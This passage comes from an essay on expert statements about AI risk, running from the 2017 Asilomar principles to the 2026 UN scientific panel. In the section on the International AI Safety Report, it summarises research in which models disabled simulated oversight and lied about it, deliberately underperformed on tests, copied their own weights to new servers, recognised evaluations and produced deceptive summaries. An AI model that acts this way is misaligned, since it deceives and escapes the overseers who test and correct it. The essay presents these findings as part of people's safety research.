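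The rule can also exclude both sides of an argument. If 60 per cent of attendees think that human-level AI will probably arrive by 2050 and 40 per cent think it will not, neither statement passes. The programme of the grant winners' workshop had panels on whether people would ever build human-level AI and on whether self-improvement would be fast, slow or absent. The principles include no answer to either question. The rule would produce this result if attendees were divided, but the organisers may never have put such statements to a vote.

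Without the vote counts, nobody can tell which of the 23 principles passed comfortably and which only narrowly. The 25 grant winners could have blocked any principle by voting against it together, since 17 opponents out of 160 were enough. Nothing suggests that they did, and people funded to study a risk are more likely to vote for a cautious text than against it. If the organisers had invited 25 sceptics instead, a principle that passed with 92 per cent could easily have failed.

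### Critics of the process

Bartosch and colleagues wrote their paper for the Federation of German Scientists, which grew out of a 1957 protest by 18 scientists against nuclear armament. They took the dangers of AI more seriously than most of the conference's critics, and they attacked the 90 per cent rule. As they saw it, the organisers assumed that technology may develop without limit unless nearly everyone agrees to restrict it. Under the precautionary principle, which European Union law recognises, they would instead have required 90 per cent approval for developing or using the technology.

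This is a good point about defaults, since the choice of rule determines whether a small minority can block a restriction or an invention. But the conference was choosing sentences for a list and had no power to permit or forbid anything. A sentence in favour of building superintelligence would also have needed 90 per cent. The argument works better against the preamble's promise that the "continued development" of AI under the principles will offer amazing opportunities. The institute describes votes on the principles, but no vote on that sentence.

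Bartosch and colleagues also objected to capability caution, arguing that societies should agree on "red lines" in advance if they do not know how dangerous AI could become. They seem to have misread the principle, which concerns assumptions about what AI will be able to do and does not rule out limits on what people may build. The possibility that AI might have no ceiling is a reason to want red lines. Their complaint fits the principle on self-improvement better, because that principle allows the most dangerous systems under strict controls and does not mention a ban. They admitted that someone would probably ignore a ban.

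Blue and Hogan focus on who was missing, arguing that the people whom AI already harms most had no voice in the agenda and that well-funded institutions with a financial stake in AI ran the process. They name six critics of the industry as absent, but the institute's list includes one of them, Meredith Whittaker. The other five are not on the list. Kate Crawford, another well-known critic, spoke on a panel about law.

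They also write that the conference focused on existential risks and "doomsday speculations", which seems inaccurate, since only one of the five sessions and five of the 23 principles dealt with such topics. But they are right that the principles neglect known harms. The list covers privacy, weapons, courts and shared prosperity but does not contain the words "bias" or "discrimination", even though discriminatory software was already a familiar problem by 2017.

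Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and one of the organisers, told Gizmodo Australia that the institute hoped to involve "a very diverse set of stakeholders", but wanted to ground the process in the knowledge of developers who understood what was coming. Paul Berg defended the 1975 meeting in similar terms, but he would have been uneasy with how Aguirre's colleagues applied the argument. Blue and Hogan quote a 2008 passage in which Berg argued that scientists from publicly funded institutions should work out rules with the wider public as early as possible, and that once corporate scientists dominate a field "it will simply be too late". At Asilomar in 2017, many of the developers with the most relevant knowledge worked for Google, Facebook or OpenAI.

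### Vague words and no enforcement

Much of the criticism was about wording. Under the opening principle, research should aim at "beneficial" intelligence, and Bartosch and colleagues asked who decides what counts as beneficial, given that autonomous weapons are very useful to the companies that sell them. They also criticised the phrase "widely shared ethical ideals" in the principle on the common good, pointing out that getting rich and applying religious rules literally are both widely shared ideals. They wrote that more than a billion people support a woman's right to an abortion and more than a billion support protecting unborn life from conception.

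Lin, who attended the conference, had noticed the same problem. He recalled a lot of talk about aligning AI with human values but little discussion of what those values are, a question he thought made technologists uncomfortable. He said an AI perfectly aligned with the wrong values would be a terrible technology or even a weapon.

In *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means*, Hibbard (2017) raised the more specific objection that the two principles on transparency were much too narrow. One requires that people can find out why an AI caused harm, and the other that an AI used in court can explain itself. Hibbard considered this inadequate because many actions of advanced AI will be too complex and subtle for people to perceive. People can investigate a harm only after someone has noticed it. As the title suggests, Hibbard wanted developers to disclose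 what their systems are for and how they work.

Aguirre defended the vagueness as a strength at such an early stage. "We hope people will interpret it in many ways," he said of the opening principle, and he thought it most important that developers think about consequences at all. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI January, 2017 Newsletter* (2017) is similarly modest, presenting the principles as material for "vigorous discussion" and as "aspirational goals", and the institute published interviews with signers such as Weld who had reservations. The defence is fair for an opening statement, but it becomes weaker as the years pass, and the list came with no procedure for updating it.

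The principles also had no means of enforcement and included no call for government oversight. Lin replied that norms can work without the "fangs of law". He cited the treaty against anti-personnel landmines, which the United States had not signed but, he said, had obeyed "so far" because the consequences of breaking such a strong norm would be too serious. The comparison is too favourable to the Asilomar principles. The landmine treaty prohibits a particular object, and anyone can see whether a country has laid one, but it is much harder to tell when a company has failed to show "commensurate care".

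Bartosch and colleagues doubted that researchers could follow the principles even if they wanted to. The principles call for cooperation and trust among developers, and for teams to avoid "corner-cutting on safety standards". The critics said that such standards did not yet exist. They also thought that a researcher whose employer wanted secrecy, for profit or for national security, would have to risk losing a job or going to prison to be open. When Gizmodo Australia raised the difficulty of openness with Aguirre, he agreed that it was an important and difficult issue, and pointed to the Partnership on AI, a new industry group, as a hopeful sign.

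Even so, Bartosch and colleagues called the principles an excellent starting point for discussion. They denied only that the list could set or enforce absolute limits.

### What people did with the principles

Nearly 2,300 people endorsed the principles within weeks, including 880 AI and robotics researchers, and the total later reached 5,720. Bartosch and colleagues credit the principles with two early effects. The University of Montreal began an open process to write its own AI principles in 2017, and some 60 scientists called for a boycott of KAIST, a South Korean university, over its work with an arms company. Bartosch and colleagues offer no evidence that either group acted because of Asilomar, and AI researchers had already campaigned against autonomous weapons in 2015.

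California's legislature gave the list its most official endorsement. Assembly member Kevin Kiley introduced a resolution in April 2018. According to Plural Policy's *ACR 215* (2018), the resolution had 73 sponsors and passed the Assembly on 25 June and the Senate on 30 August. The Future of Life Institute's *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018) reports that the Senate vote was unanimous.

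The California Legislature's *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2018) expresses support for the principles as "guiding values" for AI development and related public policy. The resolution is not legally binding, so it didn't require developers to change anything. That probably helps explain why nobody in the Senate voted against it.

Members of the Assembly tried to repeat the gesture five years later. Plural Policy's *ACR 96* (2023) records a vote of 74 to 0 for a nearly identical text in August 2023, and the last step it lists is referral to a Senate committee. Staff of the California State Assembly wrote in an analysis of the new resolution that the principles were as relevant as they had been in 2017. They were probably right, but a text without dates, figures or named technologies does not easily become outdated. Staff also described the principles as intended to put people's wellbeing above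 corporate profits, although none of the 23 principles mentions profits.

The Future of Life Institute used the list to support a stronger demand in its 2023 pause letter. The letter quoted the principle on importance and added that companies were failing to plan for and manage AI with the care it needed, a claim the 2017 guests had not voted on. A conditional principle can support a strong demand once someone asserts that its condition holds, but the 90 per cent vote applied only to the principle. A person who signed it in 2017 could consistently refuse to sign the letter.

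### Back to Puerto Rico, January 2019

The institute held its third conference, Beneficial AGI, in Puerto Rico from 4 to 7 January 2019, after a two-day workshop. The conference focused on AGI, which had been one of several topics at the earlier meetings. Gronlund (2019) explains in *Beneficial AGI 2019* that the organisers wanted to look further ahead because so many groups had begun working on the safety of present and near-future AI.

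The organisers had used a survey in 2017 to find what nearly everyone accepted, but in 2019 they surveyed the participants about long-term goals and built panels around the questions that divided them most: whether to build superintelligence, what should happen to humans, who or what should be in control, whether AGI should be conscious, and what goal civilisation should strive for. The 90 per cent rule would have kept almost any substantial answer to these questions off the Asilomar list.

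China was better represented this time. Tiejun Huang of Peking University sat on the panel about whether to build superintelligence, Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences debated possible paths to AGI, and two speakers came from the technology company Tencent. Several sessions dealt with cooperation between countries and companies. CSER, which had at least four researchers there, wrote that the discussions covered future directions, technical safety and how society could work together (CSER 2019).

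The public record is thinner than for 2017. The institute posted talks only with the speaker's approval, under a confidentiality agreement it calls the "FrieNDA", and it has no videos from the workshop. One workshop panel reported what all the small groups had agreed on and what remained controversial, but no agreed text followed. Gronlund's page lists the questions that split the participants but not the survey figures, so it is not known whether the split over building superintelligence was close to even. The programme for the last morning included an electronic vote by everyone to rank a list of action items, but the page gives neither the items nor the ranking.

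## 2023–2026: One-sentence statements and closed scientific dialogues

The best-known expert texts on AI risk after 2019 were short statements written outside conferences. Organisers drafted them, showed them to a few famous researchers and then collected signatures online. This was much quicker than the surveys and small groups used at Asilomar, and people were in a hurry. OpenAI had released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, and by May 2023 the heads of three AI companies were discussing regulation with the American president.

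Another reason to keep a text short when people have to sign it is that an extra claim can reduce, but never increase, the number who accept all of it. The Asilomar guests voted on each principle separately, so someone who rejected four could still support the other 19, whereas someone who signs a letter accepts the whole of it. If a letter contains ten claims, 90 per cent of researchers accept each one, and their objections to different claims are unrelated, only 35 per cent (0.9¹⁰) accept the whole letter. With 30 claims, the share is 4 per cent. The real decline is smaller, because people who accept one claim are more likely to accept the others.

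### The pause letter and its reluctant signers

In a letter of March 2023, the Future of Life Institute asked all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. It wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. It also called for new regulators, outside audits and legal liability for harm. Its reasons ranged from propaganda and lost jobs to machines that might one day replace people.

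Many people signed the letter although they disliked parts of it. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and critic of language models, told Reuters that it "isn't perfect, but the spirit is right". Struckman and Kupiec (2023), in *Why They're Worried*, interviewed early signers about their motives and let them check how the paper represented them. Many did not expect a six-month pause to happen. Relatively few had signed because they feared for humanity's survival, and more worried about how fast the companies were competing. Other researchers agreed about the danger but not about the pause, and did not sign.

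So the signatures were hard to interpret in both directions. More than 1,000 technologists and researchers had signed the letter, but few of them worked at the leading AI companies (Roose, 2023, *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*), where signatures would have mattered most.

### Twenty-two words on extinction

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Meyer (2023) printed it in full in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*.

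The center published the sentence without naming an author. David Krueger, a machine-learning professor at the University of Montreal, later told a Canadian parliamentary committee that he had initiated it. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, told Roose that he chose the one-sentence format to unite experts who were worried about powerful AI but disagreed about the particular dangers or what to do. He also thought a long list of proposed measures would dilute the message.

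The organisers also wanted to make it easier for researchers to talk about the risk of extinction. Krueger told the committee that extinction had been taboo for most of his career and that researchers feared for their jobs if they raised it. The introduction to the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* describes the text as a way to overcome this difficulty and create "common knowledge" of how many experts took the worst risks seriously. (Something is common knowledge if everybody knows it and knows that everybody else does.) In the launch post, *Statement on AI Extinction*, the organisers hoped to make the subject more respectable.

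Whether people sign a statement can depend on how many others already have, so the organisers did not simply open a web page and wait. In a group of 100 worried researchers, for example, the first might sign whatever the others do, the second once one colleague has, the third once two have, and so on. All 100 would end up signing. But if the first were away that week, nobody would sign, although all 100 would be as worried as before. The organisers first showed the statement to a few prominent experts, including Geoffrey Hinton, who had left Google that month to talk more freely. It then reached several large AI companies, where some employees added their names. Hendrycks called it a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had expressed their concerns only in private.

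If he was right, the long list that appeared in May 2023 may mostly show that speaking out had become easier, and it is not evidence that opinion had changed much that spring.

### Who signed and who objected

More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed the statement by the day of publication. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, the researchers who wrote the standard textbook on AI, professors at Chinese universities, and specialists in pandemics, climate and nuclear technology. The center checked each name by email or personal contact, a reasonable precaution given that someone had forged Yann LeCun's signature on the pause letter two months earlier.

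The signatories also included Eric Horvitz, who had chaired the 2009 AAAI panel that reported scepticism about a large-scale loss of control, and Erik Brynjolfsson, who had sat on the AI100 panel that in 2016 found no cause for concern about an imminent threat. Both could sign without contradicting their earlier panels, since even an unlikely disaster can be worth preventing. But the 2009 panel's subgroup on control had wanted scientists to reassure the public, and a public warning about extinction is nearly the opposite.

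Neither LeCun, who ran AI research at Meta, nor any of Meta's leaders signed. Andrew Ng, who had served on the 2009 panel with one of the signers, replied a week later in the letter *Existential Risk?* that he respected some of the signers but could not see how AI would drive humanity to extinction.

Other critics accepted that AI was dangerous but disputed the word "priority". Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), a philosopher and two computer scientists, argued in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* that a global priority should be among the most important and urgent problems people face. They doubted that the risk of a rogue AI qualified, and thought that, historically, the people who control a technology have usually been a greater danger than the technology itself. This is a fair challenge to the statement's only firm judgement, but less of a challenge to the statement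 as a whole, because the signers did not specify a rogue AI. A person who used an obedient AI to make a plague would also pose a risk of extinction from AI.

Lajoie and Sridhar, in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, made the related complaint that fear of a rogue superintelligence could draw regulators and researchers away from harms such as surveillance and disinformation. Both belong to Mila, the Quebec institute founded by Yoshua Bengio, one of the most prominent signers.

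### What the sentence leaves out

The statement gives no probability of extinction, no account of how it might happen and no remedy, so its signers could want incompatible things. Sam Altman of OpenAI favoured government licences for the most powerful models and an international agency like the one that monitors nuclear energy, while his company went on building AI. Krueger told the Canadian committee that governments should halt the race to superintelligence, and that one simple way would be to get rid of advanced AI chips and the factories that make them.

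The May 2023 statement proposed no remedy, which probably explains much of the difference between its list of signers and that of the March letter. In March the Future of Life Institute had asked AI companies to stop their most important work. In May the Center for AI Safety asked their leaders only to agree that a risk was important, which committed them to very little. Signing may even have helped them, since a licence can keep competitors out, and warning that a product might end the world also implies that it is extraordinarily powerful. But this suspicion applies only to some signers, since Hinton had just left his job at Google and a climate scientist had no AI product to sell.

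The number of signatures also doesn't show what share of the people approached were willing to sign. If the organisers approached 400 people and 350 signed, the share was about 88 per cent. If they approached 7,000, it was only 5 per cent. The press release names the signers but doesn't give the number of people who saw the text and declined or never answered. The list was still enough to refute the claim that only a handful of eccentrics worried about extinction, although the signatures of two of the most cited computer scientists in the world would have been enough for that.

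### 2025: Organisers put demands back in

In September 2025 Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines (2025) at a United Nations meeting. A red line is a use or behaviour of AI that nobody should permit, whatever the benefits. According to the news report *A ‘global call for AI red lines’ sounds the alarm*, the signers wanted governments to reach a political agreement on such lines by the end of 2026. They included Hinton, more than 70 organisations, and several people at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The organisers left it to governments to decide where the lines should be.

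A month later the Future of Life Institute went further, calling in a single sentence for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus" that it could be built safely and controllably. Hinton and Bengio signed again, but the chiefs of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, who had all signed the May 2023 statement, did not. Supporters from outside AI research included Steve Bannon, a former strategist to Donald Trump; Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser; and Prince Harry. More than 100,000 people eventually signed.

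The two conditions allow people to sign whether they think scientists will solve the safety problem in five years, making the ban a short pause, or think scientists never will, making it permanent. The wording also gives expert opinion an unusual role, since the ban would end partly because scientists agreed. The institute did not specify which scientists count, how large a majority makes a consensus, or who would measure it. The same questions make a panel's verdict hard to interpret, but here the answers would also affect when a worldwide prohibition ends.

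### 2026: A coalition against one company

*The MisAnthropic Statement*, which is about a company instead of a technology, was published on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. In three sentences, its signers accuse Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first, and of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff while weakening its safety pledges. They conclude that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company".

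The Center for AI Safety has given two accounts of its role. Its announcement, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), says the center "joined" a coalition. Six days later, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) wrote in the center's newsletter, *AISN #86*, that the center had led the effort. The statement's website lists contact addresses at the center, which fits the second account better.

A Swiss news site reported about 430 signatures by the evening of 19 November (Frank 2026, *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart*), and by 24 November there were more than 1,000. "People in this coalition disagree on almost everything," Hendrycks said. The list included safety researchers, ethicists and advocates of open-source AI, as well as accelerationists, who want people to build AI as fast as possible (Constantin 2026, *‘Not a safe AI company’*). Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute signed, and so did Guillaume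 Verdon, who founded the accelerationist movement under the name "Beff Jezos". Other signers included the psychologist Steven Pinker, three winners of the Fields Medal in mathematics, the head of the Authors Guild, and Thomas Dietterich, another member of the 2009 AAAI panel.

They could sign together because of how the center's coalition worded the charges. The first sentence reports Anthropic's warning without endorsing it, so signers who disagree about the danger can still object to a company doing what it calls dangerous. Krueger, one of the signers, thinks superintelligence may be about five years away and could kill everyone. Marcus, another signer, doubts that language models will lead to superintelligence.

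The charge that Anthropic lobbied for "self-serving regulation" covers two complaints that are even further apart. The Center for AI Safety complains that the company lobbied to weaken safety bills. Verdon fears that Anthropic will use the law to force safety requirements on everyone else, according to Dellinger (2026), in *The Accelerationists Are Trying to Stop Anthropic*. A strict new safety law could therefore satisfy the center while confirming Verdon's fear.

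In the last sentence, the signers urge people to "reject" Anthropic's attempt to amass power, which could mean selling Anthropic shares, refusing to work there, or supporting a worldwide halt. Three leaders of PauseAI, which campaigns for such a halt, signed alongside Verdon. The signers share a distrust of a company that treats its own dominance as good for the world. Their agreement is surprising, but it concerns the conduct of one business, so the list is weaker evidence than the 2023 list of whether experts expect a catastrophe.

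At least six people signed both statements, including Krueger, Hendrycks and the law professor Laurence Tribe. Dario and Daniela Amodei, who lead Anthropic, had also signed the 2023 one. Dellinger calls Hendrycks's earlier statement agreeable and ultimately meaningless for reasons like this. "Meaningless" is too harsh, since the statement broke a taboo, but it put no limit on what its signers could build.

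Nathan Lambert, an advocate of openly available models, agreed that Anthropic seeks power but declined to sign the statement because he found it too strong. Hendrycks wrote that many safety groups had told him privately that they agreed but could not sign without risking relationships or future funding. He has an obvious interest in believing this, and outsiders cannot check private conversations. If it is true, the pressure that he and Krueger had described before 2023 had reversed for these groups, which now found it risky to criticise an AI company that talks about extinction.

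Dellinger suspects that some of those who did sign acted out of self-interest. One example is Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, which competes with Anthropic. His case is complicated, because he had left xAI in 2025 and its owner, SpaceX, benefits from Anthropic's business by renting a data centre to Anthropic.

### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

While these lists grew, a much smaller group of senior Chinese and Western scientists was negotiating statements in private at the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which meet for a few days at a time to discuss extreme risks. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists four meetings up to July 2025, each of which produced a statement.

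| Meeting | Date | What the signers called for |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford | October 2023 | Registration of powerful models, outside audits, and a third of AI research budgets for safety |
| Beijing | March 2024 | Five red lines that no AI system should cross |
| Venice | September 2024 | Emergency planning between countries, and proof from developers that their systems respect the red lines |
| Shanghai | July 2025 | Safety assurances from developers, red lines that countries can verify, and research on AI that is safe by design |

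Andrew Yao, a computer scientist at Tsinghua University in Beijing and a Turing Award winner, signed the first three statements, according to the participants' page *International Dialogues on AI Safety*. Hinton signed the Beijing and Venice statements and went to Shanghai with Yao. Leading Western members have included Bengio and Stuart Russell. Leading Chinese members have included Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the technology company Baidu, who had also signed the 2023 statement on extinction.

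The scientists write the text at the meeting and then present it to influential people. In Venice, they spent the first half of the event on their statement and presented it in the second half to policy experts, including former heads of state (*Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*, 2024). In Beijing, they took their proposal to senior Chinese officials and company heads on the second day. The Oxford statement appeared just before the British government's summit at Bletchley Park.

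This method lets the signers be more specific than the people who add their names to an online list. Someone who dislikes a clause can argue for a better one over dinner instead of declining the whole text. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the Beijing text, covers five dangers:

- **Copying and self-improvement:** no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help.
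- **Power:** no system should act to increase its own power and influence unduly.
- **Weapons:** no system should substantially help people to design weapons of mass destruction.
- **Cyberattacks:** no system should be able to carry out seriously damaging attacks by itself.
- **Deception:** no system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could or would cross the other four lines.

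The other red lines depend on the one against deception, because regulators would mostly have to rely on tests to learn whether a system could copy itself or break into a power grid. A system that can fool its testers would make the results useless.

The line on self-improvement permits more than it appears to. An AI system could do nearly all the work of designing its successor without crossing the line, as long as people approved and helped with each step. Anthropic could therefore do what the signers of November 2026 accuse it of and still comply. The Asilomar principle on self-improvement was similarly permissive.

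In Venice, the scientists warned that "loss of human control or malicious use" of AI systems could be catastrophic, according to Futurism, and proposed two enforcement mechanisms. The 2023 statement had named none. Under IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, developers would have to show their own country's authorities that a system will not cross red lines such as those from Beijing. An international body could later set common standards and check that countries apply them. Countries might also refuse market access to countries that do not comply.

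Nobody has shown that developers can provide such a demonstration. Krueger told the Canadian committee that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe, and he did not expect money to change this in the foreseeable future. If he is right, a regulator who applied the Venice rule strictly would have to refuse every sufficiently powerful system. Accepting a long run of passed tests instead would mean relying on evidence that the rule was supposed to improve on. The Venice signers wanted more research on verification, which suggests that they knew the methods were not ready.

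The Dialogues are limited evidence of expert opinion because the organisers set them up to reduce extreme risks, and scientists who think those risks are imaginary have little reason to attend. It is therefore unsurprising that the participants found cause for concern. The agreement between scientists from different countries is more informative, because China and the United States compete over AI and their scientists could easily have disagreed about who should accept limits first.

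The red lines have at least drawn attention outside the Dialogues. The World Economic Forum (2025) discussed similar limits on what AI systems may do, such as a ban on copying themselves without permission, and referred to the Beijing statement. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, the organisers' account, reports that Chinese officials "expressed enthusiasm" about the proposal when they saw it, but enthusiasm in a private meeting does not commit a government to anything. After Venice, Zhang went further, saying that many governments, including China's, had used the Dialogues' results as a reference when writing policies and regulations. He is well placed to know about China, but he was describing his own group's influence and did not name any rule that a government had changed.

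## 2023–2026: Panels backed by governments and the United Nations

In November 2023 the British government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. In a joint declaration, the governments that attended wrote that "particular safety risks" arise at the frontier of AI, including misuse and problems of control. They also agreed to support a report on the scientific evidence. Scientific societies, universities and charities had usually chosen the people who judged whether AI could cause a catastrophe, but governments would now nominate some of them.

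Yoshua Bengio, who had signed the statement on extinction that May, became the chair. The interim version, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), had 75 contributors and came out in May 2024, in time for a summit in Seoul. The first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), had 96 contributors and came out in January 2025, before a summit in Paris. The team issued two shorter updates in late 2025. The second full edition, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), had more than 100 contributors and came out in February 2026, before a summit in Delhi.

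All the editions cover general-purpose AI, meaning systems such as chatbots that can do many kinds of task. They summarise research and recommend no policies. (Researchers who met in Singapore in 2025 drew on the January edition for their own list of research problems, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025).)

### Who writes the Safety Report

Each participating government nominates one member of an Expert Advisory Panel. The United Nations and the European Union also nominate one each, as has the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, since the first full edition. Governments have interpreted "expert" broadly. The 2025 nominees included computer science professors, Canada's chief science adviser, an official at the US Department of Commerce and Hiroaki Kitano of Sony.

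The advisers comment on the text but do not write it. More than 30 people wrote it in 2026, under Bengio, two lead writers and three chapter leads. Outside specialists first read early drafts. The complete draft then went to the governments' nominees, a group of senior advisers, civil society organisations and 18 companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Bengio and colleagues write that the team used these comments "where appropriate", so a government or company could ask for a change but not insist on one.

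The chair has "ultimate responsibility" for the text. According to IISD, a sustainable development think tank, Britain commissioned the report and houses its secretariat in the AI Security Institute, a government body. Bengio writes that the British government agreed to give the scientists complete independence.

Bengio has the final say over the report, so it could be criticized as his own opinion with a hundred other names attached. The senior advisers include Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, who share his concern about extinction, as well as Arvind Narayanan, who co-wrote one of the main replies to the 2023 statement, and Thomas Dietterich of the 2009 AAAI panel. None of them can overrule the chair, so the text is better evidence than the list of advisers of whether the report goes beyond his personal views. In October 2025, while his team was finishing the second edition, Bengio signed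 the call for a ban on superintelligence. The second edition doesn't call for a ban, and its discussion of loss of control is much more reserved than the letters he has signed.

### The United States drops out

The same 30 countries, including China and the United States, nominated advisers in 2024 and 2025. In 2026, only the United States did not nominate one, leaving 29 countries. Bengio confirmed that the United States had declined to back the new edition.

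The report lost little American expertise. Researchers at MIT, Stanford, Harvard and Princeton still helped to write it, and the leading American AI companies still reviewed it. The loss was political, because the government with the most power over those companies no longer had a nominee. Even this loss was limited, since backing the report had never meant agreeing with it. Every edition carries a disclaimer that the text does not represent the views of the governments that supported it. Having a nominee did not commit the United States to anything in 2025, nor does it commit the 29 countries that stayed.

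### Loss of control in three editions

| Edition | Countries nominating advisers | Wording on the likelihood of losing control | Separate section for dissent |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 30 | "Debated among researchers" | One page, headed "Differing views" |
| January 2025 | 30 | Opinion "varies greatly": implausible, likely, or of modest likelihood but worth attention | None |
| February 2026 | 29 | Opinion "varies greatly": implausible, or likely enough to merit attention | None |

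The summary of the interim report mainly recorded that researchers disagreed about such risks. It attributed much of the disagreement to different expectations about what society would do to limit the risks, how well those steps would work and how quickly AI would improve. The UK government also wrote on its page about the report that experts held different views on the risk of a catastrophic loss of control.

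The January 2025 edition was more specific, saying that an AI would need abilities that let it undermine human control and would also have to use them that way. It listed ten such abilities, including deceiving people, copying itself and developing better AI, and found "broad consensus" that existing systems fell short. There were some early signs, though. A research organisation that OpenAI had commissioned to test its o1 model reported that the model had the basic abilities needed for simple "scheming", which means pursuing a goal by evading oversight.

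The writers thought nobody could rule out AI gaining enough of these abilities within several years if it progressed extremely rapidly. If progress was slower, they thought this unlikely. This forecast is more useful than the 2009 panel's "overall skepticism" because readers can tell which observation would change the verdict.

They were less sure whether AI systems would use such abilities against people. In one experiment they cited, people working under time pressure rated an AI system's summaries of texts. The system learned to write summaries that were more convincing but increasingly false, with invented quotations that the raters took for real. Nobody had intended this, and the raters had rewarded it by mistake. But the writers also noted that human feedback had greatly reduced some other unwanted behaviour, such as offensive answers, and that AI tools could help people give better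 feedback.

Bengio and his co-authors also weighed a mathematical argument for expecting AI systems to evade control. Most goals are easier to achieve if nobody can interfere, so most of the goals that a capable system might acquire in training would give it a reason to evade control. The argument's weakness is that some of the key models treat every possible way of generalising from training as equally likely. Suppose that 100 goals fit a system's training and 90 of them would lead it to resist being switched off. If all 100 are equally likely, the chance that it acquires one of the 90 is 90 per cent. If training makes each of the ten harmless goals 81 times as likely as each of the others, the chance is only 10 per cent. Counting the dangerous goals is therefore not much help until researchers know which goals training favours.

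By February 2026 the writers could cite many more experiments. When researchers told some models to achieve a goal "at all costs", the models disabled simulated oversight and then gave false accounts of what they had done. Other models scored lower than usual on ability tests after researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions. In one laboratory study, researchers showed a model what they said were its own code and weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and the model copied them to new servers.

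Some evidence was reassuring. AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) still failed on longer tasks, lost track of their progress and adapted badly to surprises. They also could not reliably pass the identity checks for renting cloud computers, which an AI would have to rent to spread without help. But the length of the tasks that agents could complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019, so these failures were weak evidence about what agents would be able to do in the following few years.

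The 2026 edition also added a third condition, which is where people choose to deploy an AI system. A chatbot that answers customers' questions has few opportunities to escape control. The same model would have many more if a company gave it access to cloud computing and permission to run code or make payments. Loss of control therefore depends partly on everyday decisions by companies and governments, and the 2026 edition notes that competition pushes them to grant more access than they otherwise would.

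The conclusion changed much less than the evidence. Bengio and colleagues found "early signs" of the relevant abilities, but not at levels that would allow a loss of control, and thought there was still too little evidence to tell whether the behaviour seen in laboratories would grow into something worse. The 2025 edition had mentioned experts who considered loss of control "likely to occur" within several years. The 2026 description omits both that group and the time limit. This does not show that experts had become less worried, because Bengio and colleagues cite no survey for either version and the second may simply be shorter.

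The reassurance about current systems may be the least secure claim in the 2026 chapter. It depends heavily on tests, which have become less trustworthy for reasons given in the same chapter. Models now often produce signs that they recognise an evaluation, and they find loopholes that earn a high score without doing the task. For example, OpenAI's o3 model wrote in its intermediate reasoning that a set of questions might be a test of whether it would deliberately do badly. When such a model scores low, testers cannot be certain that it lacks the ability. The failures on long tasks are better evidence, because companies make money when agents finish such tasks and would quickly notice if agents could do so.

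### How the writers record disagreement

The interim edition put dissent on a separate page, titled "Differing views", after the conclusion. The later editions report disagreements within each chapter. Readers can therefore learn what a dispute is about, which they could not do from the Asilomar principles or the AI100 reports, but not who is on each side or how many people are.

The 2026 chapter cites six works for the view that human extinction is a plausible result of losing control of AI, and four for the view that such catastrophes are implausible. The sceptics argue either that AI will never develop the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. The chapter attributes these views to "some" and "others", which would be accurate whether the field were split 90 to 10 or 10 to 90. A minister deciding how much to spend would want to know the actual split.

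For the same edition, the team worked with the Forecasting Research Institute, which collects predictions, on forecasts of what AI will be able to do. The chapter on loss of control contains no comparable figures, though the team could have asked experts for them. Forecasts of an event that has never happened deserve a good deal of suspicion, but they would at least have shown how much the experts disagreed.

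In 2026, Bengio and colleagues also narrowed the scope to what they call emerging risks, those that arise at the frontier of AI's abilities, and dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. One reason was that the United Nations had set up its own panel to look at AI more broadly.

### The UN's panel of forty

At a summit in 2024, UN members adopted the Global Digital Compact, which promised a scientific panel on AI. The General Assembly created the panel in August 2025, after negotiations between governments and wide consultation, according to the Indian news site Onmanorama (2026). Its founding text, resolution 79/325, provides for 40 experts serving three-year terms. *UN Scientists Warn AI Could Cause ‘Catastrophic Harm’* (Shein, 2026) reports more than 2,600 candidates from 140 countries. The General Assembly appointed the 40 experts in February 2026.

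Members had to be outstanding in AI or a related field, and the panel had to be balanced. It has a balance of women and men, and members from all five of the UN's regional groups. The United Nations' *Panel Members* page sorts their backgrounds into technical AI research, applied AI and safety, and policy and ethics. They come from universities, companies, governments and civil society.

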